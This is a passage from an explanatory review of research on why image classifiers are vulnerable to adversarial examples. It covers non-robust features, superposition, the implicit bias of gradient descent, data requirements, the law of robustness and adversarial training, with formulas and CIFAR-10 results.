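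To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained five different architectures on the dataset in which every image moves to the next class, which was made with a ResNet-50 network. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made against ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. Shared features would produce this relationship, though five architectures is a small sample.

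Nakkiran then showed that an attacker can avoid the shared features. He trained a target network f and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, which differed only in their random starting weights. To push an image x of class y towards a wrong class t, he searched within the budget for an altered image x′ that minimises

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

The first term makes the target network answer t, and the second keeps the other ten networks answering correctly. A pattern that all the networks have learned would raise the second term, so the search has to find a weakness peculiar to f. Nakkiran tested the altered images on a freshly trained network, and also repeated the experiment with relabelled images, always moving to the next class. The results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 were:

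| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed on the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Attacks that succeed on a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Correct answers from a network trained on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Shifted answers from the same network | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new network learned practically nothing about the true classes from the attacks built not to transfer. It learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels. Nakkiran concluded that both kinds of adversarial example exist in the same network, and that PGD tends to find the useful patterns, though quirks are also plentiful. His black and white images are further evidence of such quirks, because that data has no fragile patterns to learn.

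Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that useful features were the only cause. They also saw support for their account of transfer, since the examples that did not transfer were the ones a network could not learn from. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their comparison of the five architectures, it followed the same trend.

Nakkiran's result still limits the feature account. His attack fooled the target on nearly every image without using transferable patterns, so a defence that removed only those patterns might not remove the quirks it exploited. In the PGD column, the visible features outweighed the hidden ones with Nakkiran's settings, 40.4% to 23.7%, whereas in the original experiment the reverse was true. How much a network relies on fragile patterns rather than visible ones therefore depends on how the researcher makes the perturbations.

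### Fragile features and other ways of learning

All of these networks learned from labelled images. Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful to networks trained with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same picture similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove added noise.

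They used the filtering procedure described above to make two versions of CIFAR-10, one filtered by a robust network and one by an ordinary network. They trained a network on each version with each method, fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representation, and measured the classifier's accuracy on normal test images. They then divided this by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original training images. A score of 1 would mean that the filtered images were as good for training as the originals.

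Robust features scored at least 0.791 under every method. Non-robust features scored as low as 0.307, although networks trained with labels do well on them. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues therefore argue that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, not real features of the images.

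The evidence from Li and colleagues narrows the account of Ilyas and colleagues more than it refutes it. A pattern that helps to label new photographs is useful by the original definition, even if a network trained to fill in missing patches doesn't represent it. Representing a faint pattern may do little to help such a network reconstruct pixels. Non-robust features also failed to carry over when Li and colleagues extracted them from the three other kinds of network, so the use of a network trained with labels as the filter doesn't seem to explain the result. The fragile patterns a network relies on evidently depend on its training task as well as on the data, and shared features explain transfer best between networks that learned the same task.

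### Storing more features than a layer has room for

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 look for the cause inside the network instead. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often assume that each thing the layer detects, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction in this space. In this literature, a "feature" is anything the network represents this way.

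A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. A layer that stores 100 features in it must let some of the directions overlap, and this is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, includes adversarial vulnerability among the phenomena that superposition might explain. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. When the network reads feature j from the layer's output h, it gets

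$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Few features are active in any one image, so the interference is usually small, and the network can learn to ignore weak readings. Suppose feature j overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. If an ordinary image activates two of those at strength 1, the interference is 0.2, and a network that ignores readings below 0.3 is unaffected. But if an attacker activates all 50 at strength 0.1, the interference is 0.5, and the network detects feature j even though it is absent.

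Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The network stores more features when each is active less often, so they could control superposition by changing how often features were active in the data. Vulnerability to attacks rose with superposition, except for a dip when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Conversely, training the network on attacks reduced superposition.

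Gorton and Lewis's evidence for real image networks is indirect. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to break a layer's activity down into a small number of active features. Layers from more robust ImageNet networks were easier to reconstruct this way, which probably indicates less superposition. PGD attacks also increased the average number of active features in the last stage of one network from 126 to 351. But nobody had a way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

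Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence, so the researchers can recompute the correct label after any attack. A linear network has to pass the input through a layer of m numbers before classifying it.

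When m equalled k, the network gave every class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. An attack could change the network's answer only by also changing the correct label. With m held fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew. So in this task, superposition is enough to create adversarial examples even when the labels are perfect.

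The researchers also derived the best direction in which to perturb an input, and PGD's perturbations closely matched it, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network that direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which PGD would roughly follow whether or not the features overlapped.

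They attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to correlations in the data. If features tend to occur together, a network arranges the directions that represent them to limit interference, and strong correlations leave few ways to do this. When inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights found different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Regularities in the data can therefore make separately trained networks vulnerable to the same attacks even if none of those regularities is fragile.

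Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect without the narrow layer, reducing the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

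The correlation describes the form an attack takes, not how easily it succeeds. When the layer before the output has enough room for the classes, as it does in most CIFAR-10 networks, overlap between them explains little even about the form, yet these networks are still easy to fool. Superposition in earlier layers may be responsible, but the researchers tested the idea mainly on the output layer, where they knew what each direction represented.

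More superposition does not always mean less robustness, either. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively stores. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the estimate is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active features give F = 4, which in a layer of two neurons means two features per neuron. In large networks with simple tasks, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features per neuron while making the network more robust. With harder tasks or smaller networks, it reduced that number. Gorton and Lewis had also noticed that robust toy networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, and conjectured that the arrangement of the features matters too.

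### Whether superposition replaces the feature account

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, and that it can explain the experiment with images that look mislabelled. They propose that a perturbation activates interfering combinations of useful parts of the network, and that a second network can learn from these. They did not test this explanation, and it does not fully explain the result. If a perturbation towards "deer" contained only unrelated features that overlap with "deer" inside the first network, training on it would not help the second network recognise real deer. The second network must have learned something from the perturbations that real deer share, as Ilyas and colleagues argue.

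Another reason to keep the two accounts apart is that either mechanism can work without the other. In the made-up example with the faint pattern, a network could store the pattern in a direction of its own, with no interference, and an attacker could still reverse it in the image. In the task with k classes, the evidence for each class can be read robustly, and the network is vulnerable only when it has too little room. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause, and present it as a complement to earlier explanations.

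Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect non-robust features with superposition. He gave the toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network discard exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings he tried, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of them. With fewer features to store, the network had less superposition. However, this result follows largely from the design. The attacker could change an input by a total length of about 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could easily overwhelm it. The toy network also only reconstructs its input rather than predicting classes, so the experiment does not show that real classifiers become robust in the same way.

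## Does ordinary training choose fragile solutions when robust ones exist?

Superposition makes a network fragile when a layer has too little room for its features. Ordinary training can also produce a fragile network even when there is plenty of room, every label is correct, and a robust network of the same design exists. Most of the evidence comes from theorems about small networks and clustered data, where researchers can write down a robust network and compare it with the one training produces.

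### What gradient descent favours

Neural networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so many different parameter settings fit the same data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random parameters and repeatedly changes them to lower the loss. It tends to reach some of the settings that fit the data rather than others, even when their loss is the same. This tendency is called implicit bias. Researchers have studied it mainly to explain why networks with so many parameters still classify new inputs well, according to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022).

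The simplest case is a linear classifier with weights w and score w·x. The labels y are +1 and −1, and the loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). If the classifier gets every training example right, multiplying w by a larger number lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without end and only their direction settles. Vardi reports that this direction converges to the solution of

$$\min_{w}\ \lVert w\rVert\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i$$

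An example's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by ‖w‖. The shortest w that keeps every score at least 1 therefore maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. So training a linear classifier for long enough gives the linear boundary that best protects the training examples against ℓ2 attacks.

### A hundred clusters in 10,000 dimensions

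Even the best linear boundary can be fragile. Suppose each input has 10,000 values and the inputs form 100 very tight clusters, half labelled plus and half minus. The cluster centres each have length 100 and are perpendicular to one another, so any two are about 141 apart. If a rule gives each input the label of its nearest centre, an input at a centre keeps its label under any change of length up to about 70.

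A linear classifier can also get every centre right by adding up the centres according to their labels:

$$w=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{j=1}^{100}y_j\,\mu_j$$

At any centre, the other 99 terms contribute nothing, so the score is +1 or −1, as it should be. The length of w is √100 × 100/10,000 = 0.1, so the boundary is 1/0.1 = 10 away from each centre.

An attacker can reach the boundary by moving the input one unit along each of the 100 centre directions, always towards the wrong label. The input keeps 99 of its original 100 units along its own centre's direction, but the other 99 directions now each add one unit of evidence for the wrong label, so the score falls to zero. This change has length √100 = 10, and a slightly longer step in the same direction flips the answer. The same change works at every plus centre, and its reverse works at every minus centre.

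This w is the maximum-margin solution for the 100 centres, so training a linear classifier better would not help. The summed pattern is a non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, although the individual centres in it are easy to tell apart robustly.

### A margin in the wrong space

A two-layer ReLU network can do better, because its boundary need not be flat. Its output is

$$N_\theta(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

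where θ stands for all the weights w_j and v_j and the biases b_j together. With one hidden unit for each centre, it can come close to the nearest-centre rule.

Vardi summarises what is known about the solutions that training reaches in such networks. The results concern gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough, the direction of θ converges to a KKT point of

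$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

A KKT point meets conditions that every optimum must meet, but it may not even be a local optimum, just as a curve can be level at a point that isn't its lowest.

This problem looks like the linear one but measures the margin in parameter space. In a linear classifier, ‖w‖ is also the rate at which the score changes with the input, so a smaller ‖w‖ means the boundary is farther from the data. In a network, ‖θ‖ includes the biases and the second layer, and the output can change steeply with the input even when ‖θ‖ is small.

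*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows this with two networks that fit the same perpendicular examples. The table applies both designs to the 100 centres and adds a third with only one unit per class. Every second-layer weight is +1 or −1.

| Network | Squared length of θ | ℓ2 change needed to flip the answer at a centre |
|---|---|---|
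| One unit per centre, with weights 2μ_j/10,000 and bias −1 | 200 | at least 50 |
| One unit per centre, with weights μ_j/10,000 and no bias | 100 | about 14 |
| One unit per class, with the class's centres added together and divided by 10,000 | 2 | 10 |

In the first network, the bias keeps each unit at zero until an input has moved a distance of 50 in the direction of that unit's centre. Without the bias, every input lies on the threshold of all the other units, so an attacker can slightly activate all 50 units of the opposite class. Removing the bias shortens θ, and merging the units shortens it again. Rescaling the two layers to make each θ as short as possible gives squared lengths of about 200, 2 and 0.3, which widens the gap. The most fragile of the three networks is therefore the best by the parameter-space measure.

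### From one example to a theorem

A KKT point need not be the shortest solution, so this comparison doesn't prove that training ends at a fragile network. Vardi and colleagues supplied a proof for m training examples of length √d in d dimensions. If p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different examples, they require

$$m\ \le\ \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

This allows up to about d/3 examples when they are exactly perpendicular, but only around √d when they are random points on a sphere. Each label must also make up at least a fraction c of the examples.

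Under these conditions, a single change z fools every KKT network, of any width, on every training example. The change points along the sum of all the examples, each multiplied by its label, and its length is at most of order √(d/(c²m)). Yet some network can withstand changes of length of order √d.

The proof uses the fact that at a KKT point, the weights of every hidden unit are a weighted sum of training examples:

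$$w_j=v_j\sum_i \lambda_i\,s_{ij}\,y_i\,x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad 0\le s_{ij}\le 1$$

Here s_ij is 1 if example i activates unit j and 0 if it doesn't. It can take a value in between only when the unit's input is exactly at the threshold. Suppose the attacker starts from a plus example and subtracts a multiple of the sum of all y_i x_i. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, this lowers the input to every unit that counts towards plus and raises the input to every unit that counts towards minus. The first part of the change brings any inactive minus units to their thresholds, and the rest lowers the network's output from +1 to −1 or below.

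The theorem covers only training examples, and only when there are fewer of them than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues tested larger sets by training networks on random points with random labels. They used d^1.5 examples in d dimensions, with d up to 1,000, which gives about 31,600 examples. At least 92% of the examples ended up on the margin or within 10% of it, and a single change much shorter than √d flipped the network's answers on all of these examples. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly affected the length needed. But a network cannot learn to predict random labels for new inputs, so these experiments could not show whether a network that generalises well would also be fragile.

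### Clusters of correctly labelled examples

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that it can be. In their setting the inputs form k equally common clusters whose centres have length √d. The examples in a cluster vary normally around its centre, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and all have the same label. The centres must be nearly perpendicular and not too numerous:

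$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\Big)\ \le\ \frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}$$

The training set must have at least k ln²d examples, which is enough to include every cluster, but it can have far more examples than there are dimensions. Its size also has an upper limit, which grows faster than any power of d. With exponentially many examples, some plus and minus examples would fall around the same centre, which would amount to label noise.

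Frei and colleagues construct a robust network with one hidden unit per cluster. It classifies almost every new example correctly, and flipping its answer takes a change longer than √d/8. They also show that, with high probability, every KKT network classifies new examples well, but one change of length at most of order √(d/(c²k)) flips its answer on almost all of them. Here c is the share of clusters with the less common label. If c stays fixed as k grows, this length shrinks toward zero relative to √d.

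The fragile direction is the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label, as in the linear illustration. The network isn't linear, but it is still sensitive to changes towards all k centres at once. Near any example, the robust network responds to only one centre.

This direction depends only on the data distribution, so the same change fools every network that training might reach, whatever its width or starting weights. This gives an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer even between networks trained on separate samples, as in the early MNIST experiment. It also shows that a larger network isn't automatically more robust, even if robustness requires a large network, as the law of robustness suggests.

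The data is flawless and easy to classify. When σ is 1/√d, even a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example withstands changes of order √d. In this setting, the fragility comes from the combination of network and training method.

However, the exact assumptions are strict. The 100 perpendicular centres in 10,000 dimensions are 141 apart, but the condition holds only if examples typically lie within about 0.24 of their centres. With ten perpendicular clusters and σ = 1, it holds only above about 50 million dimensions. The result also gives no cause for concern when there are few clusters, because √(d/k) is then close to √d.

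### Feature averaging and finer labels

KKT points describe what training converges to if it continues forever. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead follows gradient descent through a finite number of steps, assuming perpendicular cluster centres, very small starting weights and a fixed second layer. In this setting, the weights of every hidden unit that counts towards plus come close to a multiple of the sum of all the plus centres, and the weights of the minus units come close to a multiple of the sum of all the minus centres. The network is almost perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs, but its robust accuracy is almost zero against ℓ2 perturbations of order √(d/k).

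The proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters if the unstated constant is 1. In an experiment, the same averaging appeared with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, so the effect also occurs outside the range the proof covers.

If the labels don't distinguish the clusters within a class, training doesn't require a network to separate them. Li and colleagues therefore labelled the training examples by cluster and trained a network to predict those labels. To get a plus or minus answer, they added up the probabilities of the plus clusters and subtracted those of the minus clusters. They proved that gradient descent then aligns each unit with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting classifier withstands input changes of order √d, the best possible order.

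Finer labels don't guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues constructed another network that identifies the clusters almost perfectly and has a very low loss, but adds the sum of all the centres in a class to every unit for that class. It is as fragile as the averaging network. The robust solution fits the data too, so gradient descent's implicit bias explains why training with cluster labels reaches it.

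In a test on images, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with either its ten usual labels or two labels, each covering five classes. They did the same with MNIST, using either the ten digits or odd and even. They then converted the ten-label networks' answers into two-class answers. As the attacker's budget increased, the networks trained with ten labels kept higher robust accuracy on both datasets. This agrees with Sanyal and colleagues' comparison of detailed and merged labels on CIFAR-100. But the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was also trained with ten labels and has no robust accuracy at the usual budgets. The label "dog" may still be far too coarse if photographs of dogs form many clusters.

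### When implicit bias favours robustness

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied nearly the same clusters but changed the function that each hidden unit computes. In their network, a unit with weights w contributes

$$v\,\frac{\max(0,\;w\cdot x)^p}{\lVert w\rVert^{\,p-1}}$$

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU unit. For an input of length 1, a higher p multiplies the ReLU unit's response by cos^(p−1) of the angle between x and w, which weakens units whose weights w point in a different direction from the input.

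In the illustration, the sum of 50 plus centres has a cosine of 0.14 with each of them. With p = 3, a unit pointing along this sum loses 98% of its response to a plus centre, while a unit pointing at that centre loses nothing. Units that specialise in single centres can therefore reduce the training loss more.

Min and Vidal proved how robust two particular classifiers are. The first averages the centres of each class, and the second has units that point at individual centres, with p of at least 2. At the scale of the illustration, an attacker can flip the first classifier's output with a change slightly longer than 10, while the second withstands changes of up to nearly 71, the same as the nearest-centre rule.

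Min and Vidal conjectured that training reaches these classifiers, both for p = 1 and for p of 3 or somewhat more. In support, they analysed the early phase of training, with only the centres as data and very small starting weights. They proved that with p = 1, a plus unit that points close to the average plus direction stays close to it, whereas with p of at least 3, no plus unit can enter the neighbourhood of that direction from outside. Li and colleagues later proved the p = 1 part of the conjecture in a slightly different setting. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) credit Min and Vidal with proving that gradient flow finds robust solutions with the modified units, though Min and Vidal only conjectured this.

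Min and Vidal also trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell odd from even MNIST digits. Networks with higher values of p were more robust against a strong ℓ∞ version of PGD, and those with p above 1 were also slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. However, the hidden units did not learn the individual digits, so the theory doesn't explain the gain. They suggest it may occur because these networks' internal representations are more varied. Their result weakens any claim that gradient descent always favours fragile solutions, since it can favour either kind depending on the network's design.

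### Small mixtures in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, trace some adversarial examples to what they call small dense mixtures, which accumulate in a network's hidden weights during ordinary training. A mixture can be harmless on ordinary inputs but useful to an attacker. As a made-up example, suppose a unit's weights have a component of 1 along the feature it should detect and 0.05 along each of 10,000 other perpendicular features. An ordinary input containing just one of those other features, at strength 1, changes the unit's response by only 0.05. But the 10,000 small components together form a vector of length 5, so a change along that vector affects the unit five times as much as an equally long change along the intended feature.

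Allen-Zhu and Li studied mixtures in which a unit mainly represents one feature but has picked up traces of many others, unlike feature averaging, where a unit represents many clusters about equally. They proved that, for a ReLU network in their setting, ordinary training leaves the network vulnerable to input changes of a certain size, while adversarial training, even with a simple one-step attack, makes it robust to every change of that size. In their account, adversarial training works largely by removing the mixtures, which leaves the units with purer versions of the features they already had. They present the mixtures as one cause of adversarial examples among others.

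### Slow convergence and leftover starting weights

Even when implicit bias favours a robust solution, training may approach it slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a ReLU network with two hidden units and two training points, −1 and +1, for which the most robust boundary is at 0. Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but after t steps the remaining distance is generally of order 1/ln t. Halving that distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

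Slow convergence need not leave a network fragile, even at this rate, which Smorodinsky and colleagues call prohibitively slow. If the boundary's distance from its ideal position were exactly 1/ln t, it would be only 0.07 after a million steps, and the network would withstand changes of up to 0.93 instead of 1. Slow convergence matters more for theorems about KKT points, because a network trained for a realistic time may still be some way from one. Those theorems also exclude networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. Vardi's survey described the implicit bias of such networks, which include the residual networks that researchers often use on CIFAR-10, as poorly understood.

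The starting weights can also leave a network vulnerable. Vardi notes that in linear regression, gradient flow reaches the solution closest to where it started. It changes the weights only by adding combinations of the training inputs, so any part of the starting weights perpendicular to all of those inputs never changes.

If the training inputs are the 100 centres, training leaves the weights unchanged in 9,900 directions. Suppose the starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.01, a common choice for 10,000 input dimensions. The unchanged part of the weights then has a length of about 1, ten times that of the part that classifies the centres. It doesn't affect the output at the centres, but it puts the boundary at a distance of about 1 from them instead of 10. Training with the logistic loss eventually makes the unchanged part negligible by comparison, because the useful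 part keeps growing, though only logarithmically. The analyses by Li and colleagues and by Min and Vidal assume very small starting weights, which removes this source of fragility.

### Networks with random weights

Before training, almost any network is fragile. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. If the network's weights are chosen at random, then for any fixed input x with n values between −1 and 1, there is at least a 95% chance that a single gradient step of bounded length flips the network's answer. If most of the input values are not close to zero, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√n. For an image of CIFAR-10's size, that is about 1/55 of the input's length, ‖x‖, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design.

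With high probability, the network's output at x is at most some constant a, while its gradient with respect to the input has a length of at least C. The gradient also changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C of x, so the slope stays at or above 2C/3 there. Moving that distance along the gradient therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign.

Earlier theorems covered fully connected networks. An earlier result for convolutional networks showed only that adversarial examples exist at a greater distance, and it gave no way to find them. The new proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU but includes smooth versions of it.

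These theorems concern changed answers rather than mistakes, because a network with random weights hasn't learned any correct answers. Both Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues point out that the theorems don't settle the case of trained networks. The proof relies on the output being small compared with its slope, but training increases the scores of the correct answers and changes the slope too.

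Adversarially trained networks normally start from random weights too, so training can remove most of the initial fragility. Whether it does depends on the data, the labels, the network's design and the loss.

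## Would more clean data, or training on attacks, solve the problem?

More clean data is enough in some synthetic tasks. With an unlimited supply of points from the two spheres, the quadratic network that Gilmer and colleagues trained stopped making errors. But on the clusters that Frei and colleagues studied, ordinary training produces a fragile network even with far more examples than dimensions, so the training method matters as well as the number of examples. Outside synthetic data, Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, despite training on a massive dataset.

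### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of correct examples that a learner needs for standard accuracy with the number it needs for robust accuracy. In their main model, an input is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The plus class has an average input θ, whose entries have a typical size of 1, and the minus class has the average −θ. Each entry also varies normally around its average, with standard deviation σ:

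$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

Suppose there are 10,000 entries and σ is 5. The noise hides the signal in any single entry, but a classifier can add up evidence from all of them. A learner that has seen one example can multiply that example by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier typically gets fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs wrong.

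That classifier is easy to attack because its weights consist mostly of the noise in its one training example. An ℓ∞ attacker, who can change each entry by up to ε, can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and this sum is about four times as large as it would be without the noise. A change of 0.25 per entry is enough to flip the classification of half of the inputs. A classifier that used θ itself as its weights would withstand changes of up to about 0.9 per entry on nearly all inputs.

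Averaging several examples cancels much of the noise. With 25 examples, flipping the classifier's answer on half of the inputs takes a change of 0.86 per entry. In 100 million dimensions, with σ raised to 50, one example still gives an accurate classifier, but a change of 0.025 per entry is enough to flip half of the answers. The learner needs 100 examples to bring the required change back to 0.25. The number of dimensions has grown 10,000-fold, and the number of examples has grown by the square root of that, 100-fold.

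Schmidt and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable. For σ of order d^(1/4), and for budgets up to 1/4 that are not extremely small, the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability once

$$n\ \ge\ c_1\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

and every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of practically one half if

$$n\ \le\ c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

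where c₁ and c₂ are constants. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer also has a robust error of one half.

In the proof of the lower bound, an attacker sees the same training examples as the learner and computes the best estimate of θ from them. The attacker subtracts this estimate from every plus input and adds it to every minus input. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training examples, so no algorithm can tell them apart. With few examples, every entry of the estimate is small, so the change fits within the budget. As the number of examples grows, so do the entries, until the change exceeds the budget. The same change works against every algorithm trained on those examples, so attacks also transfer between classifiers in this model.

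The result depends heavily on the kind of data. In another model of the data, every entry is exactly +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for standard accuracy, and linear classifiers still need many more for robust accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust.

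MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a step that rounds each pixel to black or white greatly reduced the number of training digits a network needed for robustness. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network could fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, compared with a standard accuracy of about 87%. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. These experiments agree with the theory that robustness takes more data, but they don't show that enough data would make a photograph classifier fully robust.

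### Fitting data smoothly takes a larger network

The size of the network may also limit robustness. A function's Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. If the constant is small and the scores are far from the boundary, an attacker has to move an input a long way to change the answer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant L of at least roughly

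$$L\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them while keeping L constant takes about nd, where d is the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. If every value counts as a dimension, the requirement rises from about 50,000 parameters to about 154 million.

The proof first bounds the chance that a single function fits random labels. When the inputs obey concentration of measure, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it can rarely give +1 to many of the inputs and −1 to many others. Its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit the labels. This bound is close to the best possible, because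 a model can fit the labels by placing a small smooth bump around each example, with d parameters for its position and one for its label.

This law does not cover flawless labels. Without noise, a small, smooth rule might classify everything perfectly, so no general lower bound on size could hold. Bubeck and Sellke believe that versions of the law may hold without noise, but expect any proof to involve how networks learn as well as what they can represent. They also point out that stopping training before the model fits the noise could avoid the limit. The strength of the law also depends on its assumption about concentration. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a bound for any data in a bounded region, but only of order √(n/p), without the factor of d. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work has extended such laws from squared error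 to common classification losses.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. If the digits have 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the formula predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of 2021 had. Even if that estimate is right, a network that large would not necessarily be robust.

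### Training on attacks

Adversarial training changes the objective instead of relying on more data or parameters. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise Mądry and colleagues' worst-case loss, which is the maximum loss over the attacker's changes δ. For each batch of images, an inner attack holds the network fixed and uses PGD to find changes that raise the loss. An outer update then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. The next batch needs a new attack because the network has changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the most harmful.

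Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten PGD steps per batch, each changing every value by up to 2/255. An attack of that length makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The attack may also miss the worst change, so training only approximates its objective.

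Training on attacks usually lowers standard accuracy. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, in a version from about late 2020, reports a standard accuracy of 87.14% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, 7.6 points below an ordinarily trained network of similar design. The account of non-robust features offers one reason. In the earlier made-up example, to withstand an attack, the classifier must give up the faint pattern and rely on the less accurate corner patch.

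A shortage of data seems to explain part of the loss. The table lists CIFAR-10 results against AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It includes two networks with the same architecture that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020, one of them with additional images.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
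| Gowal and colleagues, no extra images | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

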